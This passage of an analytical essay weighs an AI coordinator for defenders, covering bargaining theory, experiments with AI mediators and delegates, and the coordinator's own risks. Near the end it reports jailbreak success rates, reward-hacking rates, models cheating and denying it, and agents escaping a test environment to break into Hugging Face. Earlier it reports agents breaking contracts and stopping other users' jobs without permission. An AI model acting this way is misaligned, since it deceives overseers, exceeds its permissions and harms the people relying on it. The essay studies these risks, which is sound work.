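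When each side allows for the other's exaggeration, the operator reports 2*v*/3 + 1/12 and the police report 2*c*/3 + 1/4. If *v* is 0.8 and *c* is 0.6, the reports are 0.617 and 0.65, and a sale that would have produced a gain of 0.2 falls through. The drone changes hands only if *v* exceeds *c* by at least 1/4. To find the expected gain, let *x* stand for *v* − *c*, which has probability density 1 − *x* when it is positive:

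∫ *x*(1 − *x*) d*x* = 9/64, with the integral running from 1/4 to 1.

This is about 84% of 1/6. The two sides miss 44% of the worthwhile sales, but they are the sales with the smallest gains.

Myerson and Satterthwaite proved in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (1983) that no other rules achieve a higher expected gain in this example without an outside subsidy. More generally, they proved that no bargaining procedure can produce every worthwhile sale and no others if the possible costs and values overlap across continuous ranges, neither side's figure reveals anything about the other's, both sides are free to refuse, and no outsider adds money.

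The proof covers every procedure because a coordinator can imitate any of them. The coordinator asks each side for its true figure, works out how a side with that figure would have bargained, and imposes the result. Lying to this coordinator would be like choosing a worse strategy in the original negotiation, so each side does best by telling the truth. Myerson and Satterthwaite therefore only had to examine procedures in which honesty is each side's best strategy.

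An outside subsidy can get both sides to report honestly. If the operator pays the police's reported cost and the police receive the operator's reported value, neither side's report affects its own price, so neither has a reason to lie. The coordinator collects *c* but pays out *v*, so it loses 1/6 on average, which is as much as the sales are worth. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no smaller subsidy is enough.

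Nisan and Segal describe a version for larger groups, in which the coordinator pays each member the sum of everyone else's reported gains. All members then want to maximize the same total, as in the team games described earlier. For twenty members, the payments add up to 19 times the total gain, although the coordinator can recover money through participation fees.

More computing power cannot close the gap, because the theorem already allows the coordinator an unlimited amount. The coordinator lacks a fact that somebody benefits from hiding. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*, which proposes neutral AI mediators, concedes that members will sometimes do best by misleading them. It suggests designing the system so that lying rarely helps, helps only a little, or helps only in situations that members find hard to recognise.

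### Ways to shrink the loss

Defenders can also change the conditions the theorem depends on. Schottmüller (2023), in *Optimal information structures in bilateral trade*, finds that the two sides can gain more if each knows its own value or cost only roughly. Each then has less private knowledge to exploit. Suppose the operator learns only whether its value is above 1/3, and the police learn only whether their cost is below 2/3. They trade at a price of 1/2 if both answers are yes. This rule achieves 89% of the maximum gain, and a finer division of the ranges achieves 97.5%.

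A coordinator could do this by making the appraisals itself and giving each member only a rough result. Schottmüller describes related work by Gottardi and Mezzetti, in which a mediator goes back and forth between the two sides, controls what each learns, and achieves the full gain. But members would need to trust the coordinator a great deal to let it withhold information about their own interests.

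Shared ownership is a more practical option. Schottmüller cites a result by Cramton, Gibbons and Klemperer that the inefficiency can disappear if both sides own part of the asset from the start. If the police and the operator bought the drone together, neither would know whether it would end up buying the other's share or selling its own, so exaggerating in either direction would be risky. The two figures may also be related, for instance if both depend on how likely an attack is. The coordinator can then check each report against the other, which in theory can also make full efficiency possible.

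### Interviews and past choices

AI can greatly reduce the work of honest reporting, because members can describe what they want in ordinary language. *LLM-Powered Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Assignment* (Soumalias, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on university course choices. Simulated students filled in a standard form, with realistic mistakes, and a language model wrote a paragraph describing each student's preferences. An AI proxy then read the paragraph and answered about 300 questions about which of two timetables the student would prefer. The proxies answered 72–75% of the questions correctly, and the resulting timetables were worth about 19% more to the students than those based on the form alone. An earlier method gained 14% by asking each student 20 questions.

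A poor proxy can be worse than none. In simulations with proxies of fixed accuracy, the timetables were worth 27% more than those from the form at 70% accuracy, 4% more at 60% and 14% less at 55%. Even with the main proxy, about a quarter of the students got a worse timetable than the form would have given them. Current models would probably be more accurate, since a stronger model exceeded 80% accuracy in a pilot.

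Huang, Lock and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerated Preference Elicitation with LLM-Based Proxies*, found similar savings in simulated auctions. Their best proxy reached a nearly efficient outcome with up to five times fewer questions than a standard method. To avoid overbidding, some of their proxies lowered their value estimates by a quarter.

A coordinator could also infer what members want from their past decisions. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, asked 267 people to choose between 13 pairs of lotteries and then write instructions for an AI that would choose for them. Given a person's past choices, the AI correctly predicted 74% of that person's decisions on 13 new pairs. Given the written instructions, it predicted 71%, compared with 50% for guessing. Two past choices were as informative as the instructions.

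Past choices worked better than instructions for about half the participants, instructions worked better for a quarter, and there was no difference for the rest. When participants had to choose one method, they did no better than chance at picking the more accurate one. A coordinator should therefore try both methods on each member and compare the predictions with decisions the member makes for itself. Lotteries are much simpler than alliances, though, and few organisations have past decisions about an attack by an advanced AI for a coordinator to learn from.

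An interview can also help people work out what they want. In *AI Outperforms Humans in Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment via LLM-Based Interviews* (2026), an AI interviewed people about their taste in images to predict which ones they would like. Participants' questionnaire answers indicated that the interviews had deepened their understanding of their own preferences. An agency that has never had to rank its sites might benefit in the same way.

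None of these experiments gave people a reason to deceive the AI. The simulated students did not compete for places, and Huang and colleagues assumed truthful bidders. In Ellis and Huang's experiment, the AI's choices could determine a participant's bonus, so participants benefited if it understood them. But the operator who wants a cheap drone gains by misleading the coordinator. Past behaviour is harder to fake than an interview answer, but a member that knows the coordinator is watching could turn down a few good offers to seem less interested.

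Rules that reward honesty may not produce it. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) notes that people often misreport even when the truth is their best strategy. It tests whether AI agents from four model families do the same, comparing sealed bids with a price that rises step by step, and full rankings with a series of yes-or-no questions. A coordinator may need to choose its questions carefully even when dealing with AI delegates.

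Members also lose privacy when the coordinator knows them in detail. In *AI and My Values* (2026), an AI built a profile of people's values from their ordinary conversations with a chatbot. Participants often wanted an accurate profile for their own use, but wanted to choose which parts employers, friends or family could see. A defender has stronger reasons for caution, because a record of its fears and how much it would pay would help its rivals as well as the attacker.

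### Checking instead of asking

An inspector can sometimes replace a member's claim with a checked fact. In the drone example, checking one side is enough. Suppose an AI inspector establishes the police's true cost from duty rosters and maintenance records. The coordinator can then offer the drone at that price, and the operator will buy it whenever it is worth more to them. This achieves the full expected gain of 1/6 without a subsidy. The police would make no profit on the sale, so they would probably want a fee to agree to the arrangement. If the operator agreed to pay 1/12 before either side knew its own figure, they would share the expected gain equally.

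The confidential AI inspectors that Forethought proposes would let the police prove how many spare drones they have without telling the operator where the others fly. A human inspector could do this too but would remember the records, while the members could delete an AI inspector's working memory after each check.

Inspection works better for costs and strengths than for aims. Boats, fuel and staff leave physical evidence or records, but no document shows how many casualties a government would accept to save an ally's port. Forethought also notes that current AI systems cannot properly handle conflicting digital evidence about events in the real world. A member that expects an inspection could prepare false records, so the inspector may also need cameras, sensors or physical access.

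Forethought says the security needed for high-stakes negotiation is not yet possible, and a leak from the coordinator could expose every member it has inspected. In discussing AI matchmaking, Forethought also says that companies and states can exploit sensitive information about what people want if it is widely available, while complete privacy lets criminals use the same system to collude. A coalition could limit the exposure by inspecting only the facts that would change its plan. For example, the inspector doesn't need to count the police's spare drones if the best plan is the same with three as with six.

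### Reporting under attack

A crisis can make honest reporting easier. *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading* (Figueroa, 2026) explains that Myerson and Satterthwaite's result applies when the gains from trade are uncertain. Suppose an attack on the terminal raises the drone's value to the operator to between 1 and 2, while the police's cost stays between 0 and 1. Both sides would accept a price of 1 whatever their exact figures, so the coordinator doesn't need to ask for them. The attack may also reveal facts that members had kept to themselves, such as which fences were weak.

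This only works if one side faces most of the danger. If the attacker threatens the police's sites too, the police's cost rises along with the operator's value, and the two ranges overlap again. If both ranges grow from 0–1 to 0–10, the expected loss from private information also grows tenfold, from 0.026 to 0.26. When members lend equipment without payment, each has a reason to claim that its own site is in the most danger.

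Private information also favours leaving things as they are. McKelvey and Page (2000), in *Status Quo Bias in Bargaining*, extend the theorem to a wider range of bargains and find that, under certain assumptions about preferences, even the most efficient procedure is biased towards the existing arrangement. This bias is especially harmful if the attacker has planned around that arrangement. An attack also leaves less time for interviews and inspections, and makes members' past choices a poorer guide because their needs have changed.

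Members could avoid much of this by agreeing on terms in advance, such as a fixed price at which any member under attack can hire another's drone. They would have less reason to argue for a high or low price because they wouldn't yet know which of them would need the drone. The coordinator would then only have to check who is under attack, which is easier than checking what a drone is worth.

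## Experiments with AI mediators and AI delegates

Researchers have tested AI systems on parts of a coordinator's job, such as drafting a statement that a group can accept, bargaining on behalf of one member, or dividing a scarce resource. Some experiments study how people interact with an AI mediator or adviser. The experiments most relevant to the proposal replace the human members with AI agents, which are language models that can use tools and act without a person approving each step.

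### Statements that a group can accept

Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine is the best-known AI mediator. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker et al., 2024) tested it with 5,734 participants. Each member of a small group writes a paragraph on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many possible group statements, and another predicts how each member would rank them. The system combines these rankings as in a ranked-choice election and shows the group the winner. Members then criticise the statement, and the machine revises it. The process takes about 15 minutes per question.

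Participants modestly preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators, and their views moved closer together. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) puts the share who preferred the AI statements at just over 56%. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same team, adds that the machine weighed majority and minority views fairly at first but gave minorities too much weight after receiving the criticisms. It also explains that using rankings gives members less to gain by exaggerating how strongly they feel.

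The main weakness for a coalition is that members can endorse a paragraph without committing to do anything. The coast guard and the power company might both accept a statement that everyone should contribute fairly, while each expects the other to supply the boats. Critics have also objected that good deliberation need not aim at consensus. That objection is weaker when defenders must agree on one patrol schedule by tonight.

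People may also be reluctant to use such a mediator. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a later study in which participants were less willing to join a deliberation if AI facilitated it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. That study did not test reactions to actual AI statements, so it may understate how many people would accept a mediator after seeing it work. *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (2026) compares an AI mediator, a human mediator and no mediator in disputes between a buyer and a seller. But an AI plays the buyer, so the experiment cannot show whether two angry people would both accept the mediator.

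A delegate could save members even the 15 minutes. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where AI delegates interview their users and then deliberate for them while they are away. At the time of analysis, the site had 159 agents and 140 deliberations. Opinions were more alike when delegates wrote them on their own (average similarity 0.745, where 1 means identical) than when they first interviewed the user on the topic (0.649). In one deliberation, 36 of 54 delegates began with the same four words. Delegates with longer notes about their users did not write more distinctive opinions.

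Only 33 opinions came from interviews on the topic, and similarity is an indirect sign of misrepresentation. Still, a coordinator that relied on such delegates might overestimate how much its members agree and propose a plan that they reject once they read it. Low and colleagues also compared ten ways of producing a group statement and found a trade-off between statements that reflect every delegate's position and statements that a policymaker could act on, which are the kind defenders need.

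### Bargaining with an AI's help

*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 216 people played a trading game for real money and AI players then replayed the same games. Each of the three players in a game starts with ten chips of each colour. Everyone values green chips at 50 cents, but each player has a private value for every other colour. If a blue chip is worth 20 cents to one player and 90 cents to another, a sale from the first to the second creates a gain of 70 cents for them to share.

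With three colours, groups of people captured 59% of the largest possible gain and groups of GPT-4o agents captured 62%. A program the researchers wrote for this game captured 74–80%, depending on the number of colours, but it needed the range from which the private values came.

People and GPT-4o reached similar totals but behaved differently. People tended to offer equal numbers of chips, which looked fair. The GPT-4o agents made generous offers that other agents readily accepted, and often gave away chips they could have traded for more later. The models date from 2024, and no group mixed people with AI, so the experiment doesn't show how a generous delegate would fare against a hard bargainer. Qian and colleagues warn that such a delegate could be easy to exploit.

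*Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) used the same game to test whether AI help benefits people. The 243 participants, in groups of three, each played one game with an adviser that suggested moves, one with a coach that commented on the player's own plan, and one with a delegate that moved for them. All three assistants used the same model, and players could ignore them on any turn.

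Without AI, groups in the earlier experiment had captured 54% of the possible gain. Access to delegates raised this by about 8 percentage points, compared with 3 for coaches and less than 1 for advisers. The delegates' advantage was not statistically significant after a correction for three comparisons. It may also be partly luck, because groups with delegates captured about 62%, slightly more than the 60% the AI achieved in simulations where it played all three seats, even though people let it make only about half their offers.

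The clearer result is that players tended to prefer keeping control. When asked which kind of help they would choose for another game, 44% chose the adviser, 19% the delegate and 21% no AI. Players who asked the adviser for an offer changed it 29% of the time, more often to make the trade smaller than larger. Players with a coach kept their original decision to accept or reject an offer 96% of the time. Time pressure may explain some of this, since players had a minute per turn and the AI used about ten seconds of it.

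Premise 4 in the argument for a coordinator depends on members following the coordinator's recommendations. These players often did not, even though nobody had given them a reason to suspect the AI and they lost small sums of money by ignoring it. An agency would have a further reason to keep control, because its managers would be held responsible for the AI's mistakes.

### Contracts that agents write and carry out

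A delegate that makes a deal also has to keep it. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) tested pairs of AI agents in a game where they cross a board of coloured squares. An agent must spend a chip of the right colour to enter each square, but one agent starts with red chips and the other with blue, so they often need each other's chips. They can promise to use their chips for each other's moves and then break the promise. Without contracts, the six models tested broke an average of 32% of the promises that came due, ranging from 1% for Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen-3-30B.

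The researchers then let the agents negotiate a contract before the game. In one version, another model turned the deal into a list of squares, and the game moved the chips automatically. On boards where neither agent could finish alone, both finished in 79% of games with this contract and 61% without one. In another version, the contract stayed in ordinary language, and a judge model reread the conversation at each move to decide what the contract covered. Both agents finished in only 46% of these games. They seemed to assume the contract already covered their needs, and made too few of the additional trades needed to finish.

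A vague agreement can therefore be worse than no agreement. But each model played only against a copy of itself, usually once per board, and the stronger contracts had an enforcer that never failed.

*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann et al., 2026) tested contracts without an enforcer. Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol negotiated supply contracts, mostly for catering. They reached a deal in 159 of 162 negotiations, but about 15% of the deals failed to benefit both sides. In one setting with very uncertain prices and deliveries, only three of the nine model pairings produced contracts that benefited both sides.

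The models then carried out ready-made contracts over 11 simulated weeks. Even when a partner kept its side, the models broke theirs in 16–90% of games, depending on the model and its role. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate as a customer, typically by withholding the last payment once all the goods had arrived. Making the contracts easier to fulfil did not help.

The instructions told the models only to maximise their own payoff. When the researchers added a rule against breaking the contract first, or said that the two sides would deal with each other again, the rate fell to 2.8–13.1%. Whether a delegate keeps a deal therefore depends heavily on its owner's instructions, and a coalition member that wanted to cheat could leave the rule out. The partners in these tests were fixed programs, and neither side could renegotiate, so people might find ways to save a deal that these agents would break.

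### One agent for everybody, or one each

Each organisation in the harbour could have its own delegate instead of sharing a coordinator, and the delegates could talk to each other. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared three arrangements: a single agent that read every user's request and acted for all of them, a separate agent for each user that could exchange messages with the others, and separate agents that could not. The study used up to five models, 77 scenarios and normally 20 runs of each scenario per arrangement.

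The scenarios covered four tasks in which users compete for something scarce:

- Between 4 and 16 researchers share an overnight computing budget. In one case, four of them want 288 million tokens and have 100 million.
- Four programmers need to test corrections and add them to shared code before a deadline, but there are too few test machines.
- Urgent patients call a fully booked clinic, which must move routine appointments to fit them in.
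- A group places one food order or makes one booking, and a member has a particular request, such as eating early because of medication.

The first two scores below are percentages of the best achievable result. The clinic score is the percentage of cases in which the urgent patient got a slot in time and the displaced patient got a new one.

| Task and model | One shared agent | Separate agents that can talk |
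|---|---|---|
| Computing budget, Opus 5 | 64 | 30 |
| Computing budget, Sonnet 5 | 32 | 12 |
| Shared code, Opus 5 | 92 | 81 |
| Shared code, Sonnet 5 | 93 | 78 |
| Clinic, facts spread over several calls, Opus 5 | 85 | 70 |
| Clinic, facts spread over several calls, Sonnet 5 | 60 | 45 |

In the group orders, the shared agent followed the member's request about twice as often as the separate agents. Without messages, separate agents scored only 7% and 2% on the computing budget.

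The separate agents failed in different ways. In the computing task, many did nothing. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. Agents running some other models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without permission, between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Runs with such interference usually produced more valuable work overall. Similarly, a port police force that took its neighbour's boats without permission might improve protection for a night, but it could lose the neighbour as an ally.

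In the group orders, the failure was mostly due to timing. The agent that placed the order had the request in its inbox in 94–99% of runs, but had seen it before ordering in only 47–67%. The order honoured the request 56–68% of the time when the agent had seen it first, and 19–36% of the time when it had not. Many messages therefore did not arrive in time to affect the decision, as the theory of team games assumes they do.

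Agents sometimes did better when they could not message each other. At the clinic, Opus 5 agents succeeded in 81% of cases without messaging and about 70% with it. The agents without messaging still shared patient notes, which may have contained most of the information they needed. When facts were scattered, at least one agent on the messaging team had every relevant fact by the end in 80% of the cases the team failed. Often, the agents had the information but booked a later day instead of moving a routine appointment.

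Paliskara and colleagues found a different remedy for each task. For the computing budget, they added a lead agent to direct the others. When they told the lead to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight beat the shared agent, but teams of sixteen did not. For the shared code, it was enough to tell the agents the order of priority and, for Sonnet 5, to drop the last item. At the clinic, stricter booking instructions raised the Opus 5 team's success from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the shared agent's 84.3%.

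Giving one agent sole control of the checkout did not help with group orders. Of the Opus 5 runs that had failed, 47% succeeded when rerun with this change, compared with 46% when rerun without it. With a rule that blocked the checkout until the agent had read its messages, 73% succeeded.

These results suggest that rules written in advance can supply much of a coordinator's benefit. If the harbour's organisations agreed on which sites matter most and required each delegate to read urgent warnings before moving a boat, they might not need to give one system all their secrets. The results don't show that a well-instructed team is better than a well-instructed coordinator, because the teams received extra instructions that the shared agent did not. It is also hard to know which rules to write. The researchers chose theirs after seeing how the teams failed, and defenders facing a new kind of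 attack may not get a second attempt.

The experiment also gave the coordinator an easier job than it would have in a real coalition. The coordinator received every request in full, and users couldn't strategically lie to it, refuse its decision or leave. The study therefore measures the value of planning in one place when premise 4 is assumed to hold, and doesn't test that premise. Even under these conditions, the shared Opus 5 agent lost more than a third of the achievable value in the computing task.

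Something much simpler than a coordinator can sometimes help. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents running the same model could complete up to eight jobs. Groups using the model Sol completed 6.00 on average. They completed 7.25 when each agent also saw a different number, but only 5.12 when all nine saw the same number. The agents chose the main option about equally often with shared and with different numbers, so the gain came from better spreading of choices within each group. The numbers work much like the private signals from a correlation device. Another model, Haiku, made the same choice whatever numbers it saw.

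This result is also relevant to the unified adversary, because copies of one AI that receive the same information may all do the same thing when they should divide the work. An adversary could fix this as easily as the researchers did, by numbering its copies.

### Responsibility for the whole

Teams can fail even when every agent works for the same user. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, all running the same Claude model. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost at most $1,000 per patient. The agents had to decide which goal to sacrifice, because they couldn't meet both. Treatment costs $4,000 and discharge $500, so catching 27 of the 28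 cases among the 100 test patients, the minimum for 95%, costs an average of at least $1,445 per patient.

Teams gave up more safety than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the gap was smallest for Mythos Preview, at 3 points, and 12–17 points for the others. An operator could not have predicted a team's behaviour from the model's capability or from its results on the other task.

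The researchers trace much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, where each agent leaves a problem for somebody else. Team members were less likely to run the finished program on real data. When they noticed it missed patients, they were less likely to fix it, often because the fault lay outside their assigned part. Differences in testing, noticing and fixing accounted for 84% of the gap. The evidence was weaker for the news task. Another Claude model labelled these behaviours already knowing each run's outcome, which may have made the link between behaviour and outcome look stronger than it was.

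Group chats and mutual reviews did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification from the manager with a named safety lead who could change any part of the program. On the sepsis task, this brought teams back to the level of single agents. On the news task, it came close for every model except Opus 4.6, which remained 8 points behind. Catching more cases also costs more, so a higher safety score does not necessarily mean better work. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models and treated the single agent's choice as the standard.

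The same failure could happen in the harbour. Each organisation might guard its own sites while nobody checks whether the patrols together leave a gap at four in the morning. A coordinator could check for such gaps, but the safety lead in the experiment also had the authority to repair other agents' work. A power company has no such authority over police boats unless the police grant it in advance.

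### Agents that try to break the group

Very few experiments include an opponent. In *Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026), groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents had to agree on a number, and no agent cared which number they chose. Larger groups agreed less often even when everyone cooperated, and a single disruptive agent was enough to make agreement collapse. The agents used two small models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, so stronger models may do better.

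Computer scientists have long known procedures that guarantee agreement among *N* participants when up to *B* of them behave arbitrarily badly, if *N* is at least 3*B* + 1, so a group of 16 can tolerate five saboteurs. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026) reports that language-model agents can fail to agree even with far fewer saboteurs than this limit allows. A coalition would probably do better to run a proven procedure in ordinary software than to let its delegates reach agreement by conversation.

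*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) comes closest to the situation in the proposal. It simulates a market of self-interested AI agents and compares ways of sustaining cooperation as adversarial pressure increases. Mediation worked best, with total gains 29% higher than when the agents could only communicate. The paper also tests attacks strengthened by repeatedly improving the attacker's instructions. The strongest attack combined divisive claims that nobody could disprove with tempting offers to individual agents. It reduced the gains by 13.3%, but the market did not collapse and recovered after each disruption.

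This is encouraging evidence that a mediated group can survive an attempt to divide it. However, the attack consisted of messages and offers in a simulated market. A real adversary could also hack the mediator, impersonate a member or threaten people, and humans might react to a divisive rumour very differently from AI agents.

The tests with people are also far from the conditions a coalition would face. The bargaining groups had three members, who earned average bonuses of about $8 in one study and $4.50 in the other. The longest agreements ran for 11 simulated weeks, with an AI on one side and a fixed program on the other. None of the experiments described here required organisations to keep a burdensome promise for months, or to continue trusting a mediator after it failed to prevent an attack. A more informative test would have several real agencies use a coordinator in a long series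 of exercises, while a hired team with its own AI tried to bribe, mislead and divide them. A second group of agencies would face the same team without a coordinator.

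## Errors, leaks and misalignment in the coordinator

In the experiments described so far, an AI mediator could at worst mishandle some chips, a computing budget or a simulated clinic's bookings. A coordinator for defenders under attack would hold every member's plans and perhaps control some of their equipment. Premise 5 of the argument is that the coordinator would not be more dangerous than the adversary. It could make mistakes, leak its plans, or pursue aims its members never gave it. It could also have the same origin as the adversary, and therefore the same faults. Members can protect themselves well against some kinds of mistake, but much less well against hidden aims.

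### Answers that members can check

A certificate is evidence that lets members check an answer without trusting whoever produced it. In the harbour example, the coordinator might recommend pairing the coast guard with the electricity company and the police with the terminal operator, for a total of 13 prevented break-ins a year. Anyone can confirm that each organisation appears in exactly one group and that 7 + 6 = 13. For 20 members, this means reading 20 names and adding at most 20 numbers, even if finding the division took billions of steps.

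In a small game, such as the one between the two services that share a gate, members can also check whether any one of them would gain by disobeying. They compare the payoff a member expects from following each instruction with the payoff from each alternative. Twenty members with five options each need 20 × 5 × 4 = 400 such comparisons, with the attacker's strategy held fixed. Each comparison is short if the coordinator draws from a short list of joint plans, but impractical if it might use any of the 95 trillion combinations of options. Members might therefore prefer a short list, even if a longer one would give a slightly better result.

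It is harder to check that no better division exists, but in the harbour case this happens to follow from one stable way to share the 13. The coast guard gets 5, the police 4 and the other two members 2 each. No group can achieve more alone than its members' shares add up to, so no group has a reason to leave. It also follows that however the four members are divided into groups, the groups' total value is at most 5 + 4 + 2 + 2 = 13.

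To check this proof, members must compare the shares with the value of every possible group. A laptop could do this in moments for 20 members, but a coalition of 60 has about 10¹⁸ groups. Coalitions with an empty core, such as the three states that want to seize a stock of chips, have no such proof.

Joint plans against a single opponent can have a similar proof. Suppose three defenders win only if they all pick the site under attack, out of ten. They can confirm that a coordinator's plan guarantees a 0.1 chance of winning by checking that it sends all three to each site with probability 0.1. The coordinator can show that no plan guarantees more by describing an attacker that also picks each site with probability 0.1. Against that attacker, each of the defenders' 1,000 combinations wins at most one time in ten, and so does any mixture of them. Every solved linear program has a matching bound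 of this kind. Celli and Gatti showed that linear programming solves the team's problem when a communication device is available, so members with such a device could check both what a plan guarantees and that no other plan guarantees more.

These checks don't establish that the coordinator's figures are true. Suppose the coast guard and the electricity company would together prevent 5 break-ins, not 7. The recommended division would then be worth 11, while pairing the coast guard with the police and leaving the others separate would be worth 12. The arithmetic would still look correct, because every check uses the same wrong table. Only inspections and exercises could reveal the error.

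When it is impractical to fully prove that a proposed division is sound, members can look for counterexamples. A member who finds a better division, or finds a group that would gain by leaving, can show this to the others in seconds. Forethought suggests something similar for AI arbitrators. Random audits would check the system's rulings, and a party that disliked a ruling could pay a small fee for a deeper automated review or a larger fee for human auditors. A coalition could handle disputed plans the same way, at least when it has days rather than minutes to decide.

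### What a leak costs

The three defenders guarantee themselves 0.001 if they choose sites separately and 0.1 if a coordinator draws one site for all of them. If the adversary learns which site the coordinator drew, it attacks a different one and the defenders get 0. That is worse than the 0.001 they could guarantee without a coordinator, when there is no shared draw for the adversary to learn.

Let *q* be the probability that the adversary learns the site. The defenders' payoff is then 0.1(1 − *q*), and the coordinator is worth using as long as

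0.1(1 − *q*) ≥ 0.001, which gives *q* ≤ 0.99.

In this illustration, the coordinator could leak its plan 98 days out of 100 and still be an improvement, because the defenders achieve almost nothing by themselves. If they could guarantee 0.05 without the coordinator, the coordinator would be worth using only up to *q* = 0.5. A shared secret list of random digits works just as well for drawing sites, so a coordinator that did only that would add a risk and no benefit.

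Even a tiny leak can ruin the plan, because the adversary only needs to know one site that the defenders did not choose. Learning whether the chosen site's number is odd or even would be enough.

One way to estimate *q* is to multiply how often intruders get in by how long they stay. Two intrusions a year that each last 30 days would expose the draw on 60 days out of 365, so *q* would be about 0.16. If members noticed each intrusion within a week, *q* would fall to about 0.04. Drawing a new site every day makes yesterday's stolen plan worthless, but it doesn't help while the intruder can still read the new draws. Members can also leak the plan. If each of 20 members independently has a 1% chance of revealing it, the chance that at least one does is about 18%.

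If a coordinator talks to its members, an outsider may also be able to talk it into breaking its rules. Gray Swan, an AI safety testing company, runs public contests in which people try to do this to AI models. According to its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models in the November 2026 contest, and 2.8% of the messages succeeded. The rate was 0.3% for the most resistant model and 11.4% for the least resistant. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have a 95% chance of at least one success in 1,000 tries against even the most resistant model, and an adversary with thousands of copies of itself could make that many very quickly.

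AI models seem to be weak at keeping secrets. In a 2025 contest with the UK's AI Security Institute, Gray Swan (2025) counted 62,000 successful attacks in 1.8 million attempts against 22 models. Not all of these were leaks, but Towards AI reports that attacks on confidentiality succeeded more often than the other three kinds.

The language model that talks to members doesn't need access to the draw. A short, ordinary program could pick the site and send it over encrypted links, and the model cannot reveal a site it never received. It is harder to keep members' private costs and fears from the model, because the coordinator needs them to plan.

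### How much power to give it

So far, the worst outcome has been a failed defence. Suppose that an adversary who compromises the coordinator can also use it to do damage, for example by opening gates that it controls. If the damage costs the defenders 1, as much as a successful defence is worth, their expected payoff becomes

0.1(1 − *q*) − *q* = 0.1 − 1.1*q*.

This is at least 0.001 only if *q* ≤ 0.099/1.1 = 0.09. The highest risk of compromise at which the coordinator is worth using therefore falls from 99% to 9%. For any extra loss *L*, the limit is 0.099/(0.1 + *L*).

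| Extra loss *L* from a compromised coordinator | Highest acceptable *q* |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99% |
| 0.1 | 49.5% |
| 1 | 9% |
| 10 | 1% |
| 100 | 0.1% |

In these figures, which are also illustrative, the coordinator's power matters as much as its reliability. With intrusions that last 30 days, the coordinator in the earlier example has a *q* of 0.16, which is too high if *L* is 1. The members could fix this by noticing intrusions within a week. Taking the gate controls away from the coordinator would also work, and may be much easier.

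States without a common court may need the coordinator to enforce their agreement, so taking power away from it could leave the agreement unenforced. But the control it needs to enforce the agreement also raises *L*. Possible compromises include letting the coordinator freeze a deposit but not spend it, or requiring two members to approve any order that opens a gate. Approvals take time, though, so members may feel they have to waive them during a fast attack.

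The formula also holds *q* fixed, but *q* probably rises with the stakes. Just before an important attack, an adversary will work hardest to compromise the coordinator, and a coordinator with its own aims would have the most to gain from acting on them. A failure rate measured on ordinary days is therefore likely to be too low for the days before an attack.

### How reliable current models are

Nobody has measured how often an AI coordinator would betray its members. The closest evidence is about cheating, or reward hacking, in which an AI agent exploits a loophole to make a task look complete. In December 2026, Gray Swan published how often agents cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. A Ukrainian report on the same results, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та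 Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), gives 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

A coordinator might cheat by reporting that it had tested a patrol plan when it had not. If it made 100 independent decisions with a 0.8% chance of cheating on each, the probability that it would cheat at least once would be 55%. With a 4.1% chance, the probability would be over 98%. These rates are not estimates of *q*, because faking a test is much less serious than helping the enemy, but the two may be connected. InternetUA mentions an Anthropic study from August 2026, which found that models that learned to cheat in training went on to more serious kinds of misbehaviour. It also mentions a July incident in which OpenAI agents escaped a controlled test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts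 AI models, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

The UK's AI Security Institute tested five AI models for cheating on cybersecurity tasks. It counted a model as cheating if the model went outside the scope of the task or did something the rules explicitly prohibited, and no instructions encouraged it to. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five cheated and that most would not admit it when asked. The institute used another AI to detect the cheating and treats its figures as lower bounds because that AI may have missed some cases.

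The models sometimes broke rules they understood. According to The Decoder, GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions and then carried them out, while Claude Mythos Preview recognised the rules but made exceptions to them. Kouremetis (2026) tested 22 models in *Every Model Cheats* and found that explicit instructions not to cheat greatly reduced cheating overall but did not end it.

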